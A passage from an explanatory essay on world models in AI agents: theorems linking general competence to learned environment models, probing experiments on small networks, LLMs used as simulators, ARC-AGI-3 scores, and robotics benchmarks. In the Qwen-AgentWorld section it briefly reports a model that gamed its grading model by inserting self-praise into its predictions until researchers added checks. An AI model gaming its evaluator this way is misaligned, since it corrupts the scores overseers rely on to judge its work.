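RoboJEPA is a rough test of whether the amount of sensory data is what matters. Its predictor trained on 15,022 hours of robot video, close to the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, and it relied on an encoder that had already learned from other video. It can pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. A four-year-old can also get dressed, play hide-and-seek and help to lay the table. Children inherit a brain that evolution has prepared for learning, and they choose what to look at and touch, whereas RoboJEPA learned from recordings of robots controlled by people and other programs. Those differences probably explain more of the gap than the number of hours.

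## What has been proved about capable agents and world models

In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view to LeCun and Marcus, arguing that the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look at the door, and what it sees will never be out of date. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, in machines that sense, act and sense again.

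He rejected the traditional kind of AI model, in which every object has its own counterpart inside the machine. Critics took him to mean that a robot should have no internal picture of the world, but *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that borrows his title, quotes his reply: "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world."

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves. For a robot, this might include what will happen if it pushes a door, which it can't tell just by looking. Learning good habits for each situation can't replace this knowledge. Anyone who can question the agent can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

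An older result sounds similar but proves much less. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published their "good regulator theorem", which states that anything good at controlling a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that an ideal controller follows a fixed rule, which Conant and Ashby count as the model. Even a controller that does the same thing in every situation could meet that standard.

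### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The new theorem uses five terms:

- An *environment* is a finite set of states and at least two actions. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- A *goal* is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence or offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.
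- The *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- The *failure rate*, d, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.
- A *world model* is an estimate of P for every combination of state, action and next state. This is the predictor that LeCun has in mind, not merely a description of the current scene.

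Suppose an agent keeps its failure rate to d or less on every goal of depth n or less. Then its choices determine an estimate of each P, and the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

The table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 501 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
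| 4,501 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

The last row is the most surprising. An agent that performs only a tenth as well as the best possible one still needs an accurate world model if it can maintain that performance on very long goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 501 could have an error of 0.002, twice the true probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Many of the sceptics' complaints are about rare events, such as the closed construction zone that several Waymo cars drove into, and the theorem doesn't require an agent to know about those.

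### How an agent's choices reveal its model

Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp with probability 0.3. The agent has experience of the button, but the person questioning it doesn't know the probability. The questioner asks the agent to press the button ten times. The agent succeeds if its first move is action A and the lamp comes on at most *k* times, or if its first move is action B and the lamp comes on more than *k* times. It can't influence how often the lamp comes on, so it should choose the action that matches the more likely outcome.

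| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

The questioner goes through the values of *k* in order and sees the agent switch from B to A at *k* = 3. The best possible agent would switch there only if P were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so 3/10 is a good estimate of P. With 100 presses, the range would be about 0.01 wide. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model. The questioner needs only the agent's first move each time, so the agent never has to press the button.

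An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong value of *k*. With a failure rate of 0.1, it still has to choose B at *k* = 2, because B would give it a 62% chance of success and A only 38%. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. The questioner can compensate by asking about more presses.

Each press involves two sub-goals, getting into position to press the button and then seeing the right result. The first move adds one more, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21. For a perfect agent in this example, the theorem's general bound on the error is 0.14, while the true error is under 0.06.

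These are strange goals. Few people who can cook a meal would be good at judging whether a lamp will come on at most three times in ten. The ten-press question also covers 1,024 sequences of on and off. Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the agent could choose between the lamp coming on at the first press and the lamp staying off for several presses in a row. The lamp has a 30% chance of coming on at the first press, a 34% chance of staying off for three presses and a 24% chance of staying off for four. The agent therefore prefers the lamp staying off when that means three presses, but not when it means four. This switch happens only if P is between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten-press question gave.

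### What happened when the researchers tried it

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. A program then queried the agents and estimated the probabilities, with the following average errors.

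| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The program still recovered fairly accurate models as long as the agents did well on average. This is encouraging because no real agent is likely to be competent at everything.

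Longer goals stopped helping beyond a certain length, probably because the agents had no more knowledge to reveal. In 10,000 steps, they had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 trials is typically off by a few hundredths.

The experiment is weak evidence about model-free agents because the researchers built its agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The program had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that querying an agent can uncover a model it already has, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one. Testing that would have required querying agents trained only to act.

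### Agents with short horizons or a single goal

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model in this sense. Suppose an agent wants a lamp to come on immediately and can press a red button or a blue one. It only has to know that red is more likely to work. It would choose red whether the probabilities were 90% for red and 80% for blue or 20% and 10%, so its choice doesn't reveal either number.

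Richens and colleagues proved this for all one-step goals by considering an environment in which every action has the same effect, so every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. Even if an agent always chooses perfectly for one-step goals, an observer can't learn anything certain about those probabilities from its choices. Much of the behavior Brooks had in mind, such as a robot turning away from a wall when it senses one, requires little more than pursuing one-step goals.

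The one-step result is about choosing the best action, whereas pretraining penalises a language model for assigning the wrong probability to the next token. A network that always identified the most likely token but assigned it the wrong probability would have a higher loss than one that got both right. The result therefore doesn't show that a language model needs no model of its text, even though it predicts one token at a time.

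An agent with one long-term goal also needs to know little about its environment, whereas universal competence requires a full model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for a single reward contains only *s* × log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *s* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store six letters of text. A full model of the same environment contains up to 2,000 probabilities.

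This supports part of Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialists. A machine that only folds laundry can ignore most of how the world works, while one that takes on any goal can't. It also weakens their case against generality, because an agent that has learned to achieve a few simple kinds of goal well enough may already have the information it needs for many others. Richens and colleagues suggest this as one reason agents can develop abilities they weren't trained for. But an agent may have the information without being able to use it.

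### Random choices and hidden information

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and many agents trained by reinforcement learning choose their actions that way too. Cifuentes extended the theorem to such agents, but only if their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between A and B would succeed half the time, whatever P was. Even if the best possible agent always succeeded, the coin-tosser's failure rate relative to it would be only one half on these questions, and its choices would reveal nothing about P.

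Random choices also make the recovered model less accurate. At depth 501, with a failure rate of 0.1 and P at 0.5, the largest possible error rises from 0.03 to 0.05.

Cifuentes then allowed parts of the environment to be hidden, as they nearly always are in reality. A cook, for example, can't see whether an egg is bad before cracking it. The theorem still holds, but for a rather disappointing reason: the agent needs intelligence only to make the first choice between A and B. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. It also has unlimited time, so it can wander at random until it reaches the right place.

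Cifuentes acknowledges that if goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and every state looked the same, the best agent wouldn't need to know the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension is valid, but it doesn't show that an ordinary competent agent in a partly hidden world must have a full model of that world.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a more convincing account of hidden information. The agent bets on what it will observe after a series of actions. Yes-or-no bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent should bet "yes" whether the chance is 60% or 90%. A questioner can find the probability by letting the agent choose between its bet and lotteries with known odds. If the agent prefers its bet to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but not to one with an 80% chance, it must put the probability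 between 70% and 80%.

Nayebi also proves that success requires memory. Suppose two pots of soup look identical, but the cook has salted only one. Adding salt now has a 90% chance of ruining the salted pot and a 90% chance of improving the other. An agent that doesn't remember which pot was salted will bet correctly on the result only half the time on average, while an agent that remembers will be right 90% of the time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which of many environments it is in. The agent can learn this only from experience, so whatever it knows about its particular environment must be in its memory. This is much closer to the situation of a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the memory it requires is much closer to the ability that GPT-5 lacked when it scored zero for storing new memories.

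Nayebi's results assume only that the agent does well on average, not on every goal. This assumption is much more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker. In the original theorem, the error eventually falls towards zero as the goals get longer. In Nayebi's version for fully visible environments, an average failure rate of 10% allows an average error of at least 0.1, however long the goals are.

Guaranteeing an average error of that size is useless in a large environment. If there are 1,000 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so a person who knew nothing and guessed zero for all of them would have an average error of only 0.001. The average-case guarantee is therefore useful only for small environments or agents that almost never fail.

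### Which side of the dispute does the theorem support?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They are right if "model-free" means that an agent never learns how its environment works. This supports LeCun and Marcus, who have long said that general competence requires such knowledge, and it means that nobody building a general agent can avoid the difficulty of acquiring it. It also implies that no training method can produce an agent that reliably achieves long-term goals in areas where nobody can learn to predict the effects of actions.

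The theorem applies to every design and training method. If reinforcement learning turned an LLM into an agent that met the conditions, that agent would contain a world model, even though no engineer had put one there. The theorem is therefore not a reason to adopt LeCun's proposal to build agents with explicit world models, although the researchers think it is. It also doesn't settle whether LLMs will ever become general agents, which LeCun denies and supporters of scaling expect.

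The theorem gives critics of LLMs a way to make their complaint precise. If they find an environment where an LLM's predictions are badly wrong, the LLM should fail at some long goals there. Supporters of scaling can reply by showing that it succeeds at those goals.

AGI in the default sense might not need to meet the theorem's conditions. The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible agent, whereas an AGI only has to outperform people. Suppose people achieve some class of goals of depth 501 only 1% as often as the best possible agent would. A machine that matched them would have a failure rate of 0.99, and its estimate of a probability of 0.5 could be wrong by as much as 0.32. If people manage with patchy models of the world, a machine could surpass them with a patchy model too.

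### Kitchens are harder than the theorem's environments

The proof requires that an agent can get from any state to any other, because the agent has to be able to return and try again. This rules out permanent mistakes, such as breaking an egg in a real kitchen. Foresight seems most valuable when there is no second chance, so the theorem leaves out the cases where the informal argument for world models is strongest. Those cases may well require a model too, but this proof doesn't show that they do.

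The theorem also applies only when the environment stays the same. An agent can satisfy it by knowing that smoke and a ringing alarm go together, without knowing which causes which. If someone disconnects the alarm, the agent needs to realise that silence no longer means there is no fire. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can cope with enough changes of this kind must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect. Together, the two results imply that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

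Even a perfect table of probabilities isn't enough to answer some causal questions. It can give the chance that a guest will enjoy unsalted soup, but if a guest disliked the salted soup, it generally can't show whether they would have enjoyed it without salt. Nayebi proves that this limit remains even when an agent is perfect at all the goals in the test. People make such judgements all the time when they learn from mistakes or assign blame, so a world model in the theorem's sense lacks part of common sense.

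The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, and doesn't show how to build one. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is too strong. It proves that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit on every goal of every depth. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound, as in LeCun's argument about long tasks. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best agent to succeed at a step it must repeat 500 times, it will complete the whole task less than 1% as often.

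This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies up to a chosen depth. But it makes the last row of the error table less impressive, because few imperfect agents could keep their failure rate even as low as 0.9 over thousands of steps.

Lu and colleagues think it is more realistic to ask which parts of the world an agent understands. An agent shopping online may depend heavily on knowing what happens when it logs in, and hardly at all on knowing how the rest of the site works. Their procedure tests an agent's knowledge of one such step at a time, using goals whose chance of success depends only on that step. It compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it can check an agent in a simulator but can't discover unknown facts. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that if an agent is competent at only a limited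 set of aims, its policy must contain a model of the actions relevant to those aims but need not model everything else, and Brooks was willing to allow partial models of this kind.

Finally, an agent can contain the information in a world model without using it to plan. For example, an agent could be an enormous table that lists the right move for every goal in every situation. A questioner could calculate the environment's probabilities from those moves, so by this definition the agent contains a world model. But the agent itself only looks up moves and never predicts anything.

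Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. A table of that size is impossible in practice, and a network with limited memory can save space by storing a compact model and reusing it. A very general network would therefore probably use something like a world model, but the theorem doesn't prove this. To test it, researchers would have to find what seems to be a model inside the network, change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

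## What experiments show about world models inside language models

Researchers have three main ways to look for a world model in a trained network.

- They can *read* the state of the world from the network's internal activity. A network processing text produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to turn those numbers into a fact, such as whether a square on a board is empty.
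- They can *alter* the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.
- They can *check the behaviour* alone, by testing whether the network's answers all fit one consistent world.

Reading information from inside a network shows that it is present, and altering that information can show that the network uses it. Outsiders can often only check a model's behaviour, because most leading companies don't publish their models' parameters.

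### A board inside a network

Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the first two methods in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the moves of about 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Othello players trap lines of the opponent's discs to flip them to their own colour. The network received only lists of squares such as "D3, C5", with no description of the board. After training, the next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

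Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network on the rest. Its rate of illegal moves rose only to 0.02%.

A probe read the contents of the squares from the trained network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network. The untrained network serves as a baseline because a flexible probe can work out part of the board by itself.

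The researchers then altered the activations in mid-game until the probe decoded a slightly different board. If this change had no effect on the network's output, its list of legal moves would have contained 2.7 errors on average for the new board. It contained 0.12, so the network was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves. The method worked even for boards that cannot arise in a real game.

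A simpler kind of probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, had failed to find the board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network tracked "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and with those labels the simple probe worked almost perfectly. A probe may therefore fail simply because researchers looked for the wrong description.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis on LessWrong, found that the network works out the state of the board with many narrow rules that each cover a few squares. The network seems to have an accurate model of the board but no single general rule for flipping discs.

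In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether ordinary language models encode the locations of places. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained a probe to predict each place's coordinates from a model's internal activations. For the largest model, each predicted coordinate was a weighted sum of 8,192 activations, and the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in location worldwide but only about 36% within New York City. Larger models generally did better, and similar probes could predict the dates of historical figures and news stories.

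Marcus objected that nearby places tend to appear in the same texts, so word statistics alone would produce some geographical pattern. The models may have learned from those statistics, but they still learned roughly where places are. His objection is stronger if a world model has to predict the effects of actions, because a model could encode the coordinates of Paris without being able to predict what happens when someone misses a train to the city.

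### Good directions from a bad map

A network can predict very well and still have an incoherent model of the world. Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training networks on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. Their main network almost always gave valid directions between two points. But when they forced it to take a different legal turn at 1% of its steps, its success rate fell to about 67%. The map they reconstructed from its directions contained streets that don't exist, including some that would need flyovers above other streets.

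In one test, two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are going to the same place, so the same directions should work for both. The network often treated them differently.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem inside small networks trained to navigate artificial street maps. They compared the activations for different routes that shared a destination and a next position, and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. Networks trained to predict one step ahead averaged 0.22, although they completed about 97% of their routes. Training networks to predict four steps ahead raised the average similarity to 0.32.

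Predicting further ahead also caused a new kind of error. Suppose the only routes in the training data are A to C to E and B to D to E. A network that predicts two steps ahead learns that C and D both lead to E, and starts to treat them alike. In the researchers' simplest example, this strengthened a link from A to D, even though no route in the data goes from A to D. Extra training to make the predicted steps match the network's later activations raised the average similarity to 0.38 and reduced these false links.

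The choice of training data mattered too. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on random routes had much better maps than those trained on efficient ones, and handled detours far better. Similarly, random Othello games produced a more coherent model than championship games. Experts rarely make bad moves, so a network trained only on their games gets few examples of what follows a bad move.

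In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², so doubling the distance *r* between them should cut the force to a quarter. The network's predictions didn't follow this law. The formulas that fitted them best made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

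This is less surprising than it sounds, because Kepler also described orbits accurately without Newton's law. But Newton's law applies to both planets and falling apples, and a network that has learned only the shapes of orbits can't connect the two.

### Language models as simulators

Studies of newer models often ask an LLM to simulate an environment. When an agent types "open the fridge", for example, the LLM has to predict what the real program would print next. Zhu explains that ordinary pretraining might teach this skill because, when a text describes an action and then its result, predicting the next words means predicting the result.

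*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in several text-based environments. The table shows how often a model predicted the next state exactly.

| Model | Household tasks | Science experiments | Text adventure | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, given three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on each environment | 99.9% | 98.6% | 71% | 79% |

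Requiring an exact match is a harsh standard. GPT-5 scored only 13% on the science experiments when it had no examples, probably partly because it had trouble with the answer format.

The researchers also let agents complete whole tasks inside the trained simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. In the household, these replays succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when they worked there directly. In the shop, the figure was 67%, mainly because the simulator invented search results. When the researchers gave the simulator the real search results at the start, the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The failures therefore came more from missing facts about the shop's stock, which nobody could deduce, than from a bad model of how shopping works.

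These results are impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters, and it also did well in rooms with unfamiliar layouts. But for the household and science tasks, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things hidden from the agent. Othello-GPT had a similar advantage, because the moves it received determined the state of the whole board. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not start with complete information, because it would have to find out what is in the drawers.

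Varied experience helped here too. When a simulator of the science experiments was trained only on GPT-4o's attempts, it worked badly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose replays succeeded 49% as often as its direct attempts. Training the simulator on the same amount of data, drawn from attempts by four different agents, raised this to 81%.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained a much broader simulator on more than 10 million records of agents using phones, websites, programming tools and other software. Another model graded the simulator's predictions against what had really happened, marking them for accuracy, consistency and similar qualities. The simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8 without special training as simulators. General-purpose models had therefore learned almost as much about these environments as a model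 built to simulate them.

All the models were worst at predicting web searches, where none scored above 38. After reinforcement learning only on a command-line terminal, a smaller model's score rose from 52 to 63.5 for software engineering and from 20 to 32 for search. These gains suggest that it learned something general about how computers respond to actions, but it may also have learned what earns high marks from the marking model. In one part of the project, a model learned to raise its marks by putting praise for itself in its predictions, and the researchers had to add checks to stop it.

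### A perfect simulator that agents didn't use well

Predicting what an action will do helps an agent only if it consults the prediction at the right time and acts on it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving agents a copy of their environment where they could try any action before taking it. The copy's predictions were perfect, so any failure to benefit came from how the agent used them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes, moving around a house and controlling a simulated robot arm.

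| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |

Most of the nine models did worse when given a perfect simulator, although a good planner never should, since it can ignore the simulator. Forcing the models to use it lowered their performance further. Some repeatedly simulated the same few actions without making progress. Others used a simulation only to confirm a plan they had already chosen.

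GPT-5 did benefit on some tasks, with its success rate rising from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% on the box puzzles. The study left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost, and GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about today's best agents.

Li and colleagues got better results by deciding in advance when an agent should look ahead. In their online shop, a purchase was irreversible and ended the task, so they made agents simulate each purchase first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to four checks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 51% to 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%, even though the simulator was imperfect.

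A language model that always trusts an imperfect world model can do worse than it would alone. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested small models on three sets of tasks that involve calling software tools. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63% of the time alone, 51% when it always followed its world model, and 92% when it followed the world model only if the advice passed a reliability check. The drop from always following it came entirely from one set of tasks, where success fell from 69% to 22.5%.

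It has been proved that an agent's failures alone can't always show whether its predictions were bad or it made bad use of good ones. A foolish move by an LLM therefore doesn't prove that it has no world model.

### From half a percent to every game

The ARC-AGI-3 games test whether an agent can build a world model and use it, since players have to discover the rules themselves. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. In the most common failure, which it called "true local effect, false world model", the model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood how the game worked. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen that one control turned the bucket and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan.

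In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a mistaken theory of what clicking did. The theory failed on the second level, but the model kept it and never recovered. The taxi network failed in much the same way, giving good directions until something forced it off its usual route.

Scores then rose very quickly. The last column shows results with a developer's own system for preserving the model's reasoning.

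| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports results announced on 4 December. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list and is probably a score with reasoning preserved, because it is so far above the model's standard score.

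The gap between the two columns suggests that these models can work out the rules but lose track of some of what they have learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from July. No frontier model had got past the first level of the bucket game in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. Testing it only in the official set-up would have made its model of the game look much worse than it was.

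An agent can also keep its world model in ordinary files, where researchers can read it without using a probe. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions at a time and writes down which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The agent used a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard.

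Developers may have trained their models for this type of game, though probably not on the test's hidden games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

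Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Practice on similar games probably explains part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, but it can't easily explain all of it, because a model that finishes nearly every hidden game in fewer actions than the typical human must be working out most of the rules as it plays.

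### Do the failures of small networks carry over?

The taxi and planet networks each learned one task from one kind of data, and their training did not favour a correct map over a rough one that predicted the next step equally well. A frontier model is trained on text about street grids and gravity and on many other tasks, and it can draw up a map or write a program when it needs one. We should not use the taxi network's 67% to estimate how often a frontier model will fail.

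But the general warning also applies to frontier models, which can predict well without a coherent world model. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro some of the forces in a simulated solar system and asked them to predict the rest. Newton's law of gravitation appeared many times in their training data, yet their predictions didn't follow it. Opus 4.7's errors in spring 2026 had the same pattern. Since then, frontier models have largely overcome this problem in small games with fixed rules, which is good evidence for the view that world models will improve with scale.

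Defenders of LLMs also point out that people's mental models are patchy. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that most people they asked thought San Diego was west of Reno. San Diego is east of Reno, but people reason that it must be west because California is west of Nevada. Many people who ride a bicycle every week can't draw one that would work.

This is a fair reply to the claim that a system with a flawed map can't be intelligent, but it doesn't justify the taxi network's failures. A human driver with a distorted map of Manhattan can still get round a closed street by looking at the signs, noticing a mistake and trying again. People's models are inaccurate, but they usually fail gradually and people can repair them. So the best test of an LLM is whether it recovers when its predictions turn out to be wrong. Recent models have become much better at this in the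 ARC games.

### Common sense and physical reasoning

The gap between LLMs and people on written questions has shrunk quickly. SimpleBench tests models with trick questions about everyday situations. In one, someone drops ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying, and the model has to say how many whole cubes are left a few minutes later. The answer is none, but a model that treats this as arithmetic will add up the cubes. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42% in 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% in November 2025, compared with 84% for a small group of people.

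Pictures and video were harder for the models. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A person who sees it can infer that there is a pool below the edge of the frame, foresee the splash, and work out what would happen if the pool were empty. Qian and colleagues included four sets of questions on different kinds of spatial reasoning. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly on one set, but only 38% on another that requires combining several images. Guessing would score 25% on that set, and people score about 97%.

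The researchers offered the models a video generator to help them imagine the scenes, but GPT-5 never used it. Models that did use it gained little. They often gave it vague instructions, got an ambiguous video back and became more confused.

In June 2025 Meta published IntPhys 2, a test that uses videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People could nearly always tell which events were possible, but most models were close to guessing in complex scenes. These included LLMs that can watch video and a version of Meta's V-JEPA, which follows the design LeCun favours. Learning from video instead of text had not solved the problem at that time.

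These visual results are at least about a year old, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can change in six months. They are good evidence that models acquired common sense in words before they did in pictures, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

### From text to real kitchens

A model with 7 billion parameters predicted 99.9% of the results of an agent's actions in the text-based household that Li and colleagues used. Real housework is much harder. In the text version, "take the mug" is a single action that works whenever the mug is within reach. A robot has to find the mug, choose where to grip it, squeeze with the right force, and notice if it slips.

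Qian and colleagues' tasks show part of this difference. Without a simulator, GPT-5 succeeded in 74% of attempts to move around a simulated house but only 19% of attempts to control a robot arm. The older GPT-4o managed 51% with the arm, so GPT-5's improvements did not help there. But GPT-5 also did badly at a game with simple rules, succeeding in only 6% of attempts at the box puzzles, which need no physical skill.

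In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots had to do 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning entry earned 26% of the available marks, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The model was trained specifically to control robots, so the use of a chatbot doesn't explain the low score.

Mechanical limits explain some of the difficulty, but probably not most of it. In early 2024, Stanford researchers showed their two-armed robot Mobile ALOHA cooking a three-course meal while a person controlled it. The robot could do far less on its own with the same hardware, so most of what it lacked was the control the person provided.

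The person supplies judgement as well as fine control, which the default definition of AGI leaves out because it is a physical skill. In October 2025 the company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, which had LLMs control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and do tasks such as delivering butter to someone. The LLMs made only the high-level decisions, so they didn't need dexterity. They had to work out which package probably contained the butter, notice that the recipient had moved, and wait until the recipient had taken the butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot.

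## Where goals and values come from

An agent needs values as well as a world model to choose an action, because it has to rank the outcomes that the model predicts. Without values, a robot could know where the butter is and who wants it, and still have no reason to fetch it.

Decision theory combines the two with a simple rule. For each action, multiply the probability of every possible outcome by the value of that outcome, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total:

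total = Σ P(outcome) × value(outcome)

If an agent valued every outcome equally, all its actions would have the same expected value, because the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes add up to 1. Even a perfect world model wouldn't help it choose between them.

Suppose three cooks can each fry a fish or bake it. Frying gives a 70% chance of an excellent dinner and a 30% chance of a burnt one, while baking gives a 95% chance of a decent dinner and a 5% chance of a burnt one. One cook is competing for a prize, which a decent dish is unlikely to win. The other two are parents with hungry children, and one of them wrongly believes that frying works 95% of the time.

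| Cook | Value of excellent, decent, burnt | Believed chance that frying works | Total for frying | Total for baking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | 10, 4, 0 | 70% | 7.0 | 3.8 | Fry |
| Parent | 10, 9, 0 | 70% | 7.0 | 8.55 | Bake |
| Overconfident parent | 10, 9, 0 | 95% | 9.5 | 8.55 | Fry |

The competitor and the first parent make the same predictions but choose differently, because they value a decent dinner differently. The two parents have the same values, but the overconfident one makes the worse choice, since frying is really worth only 7.0 to either of them.

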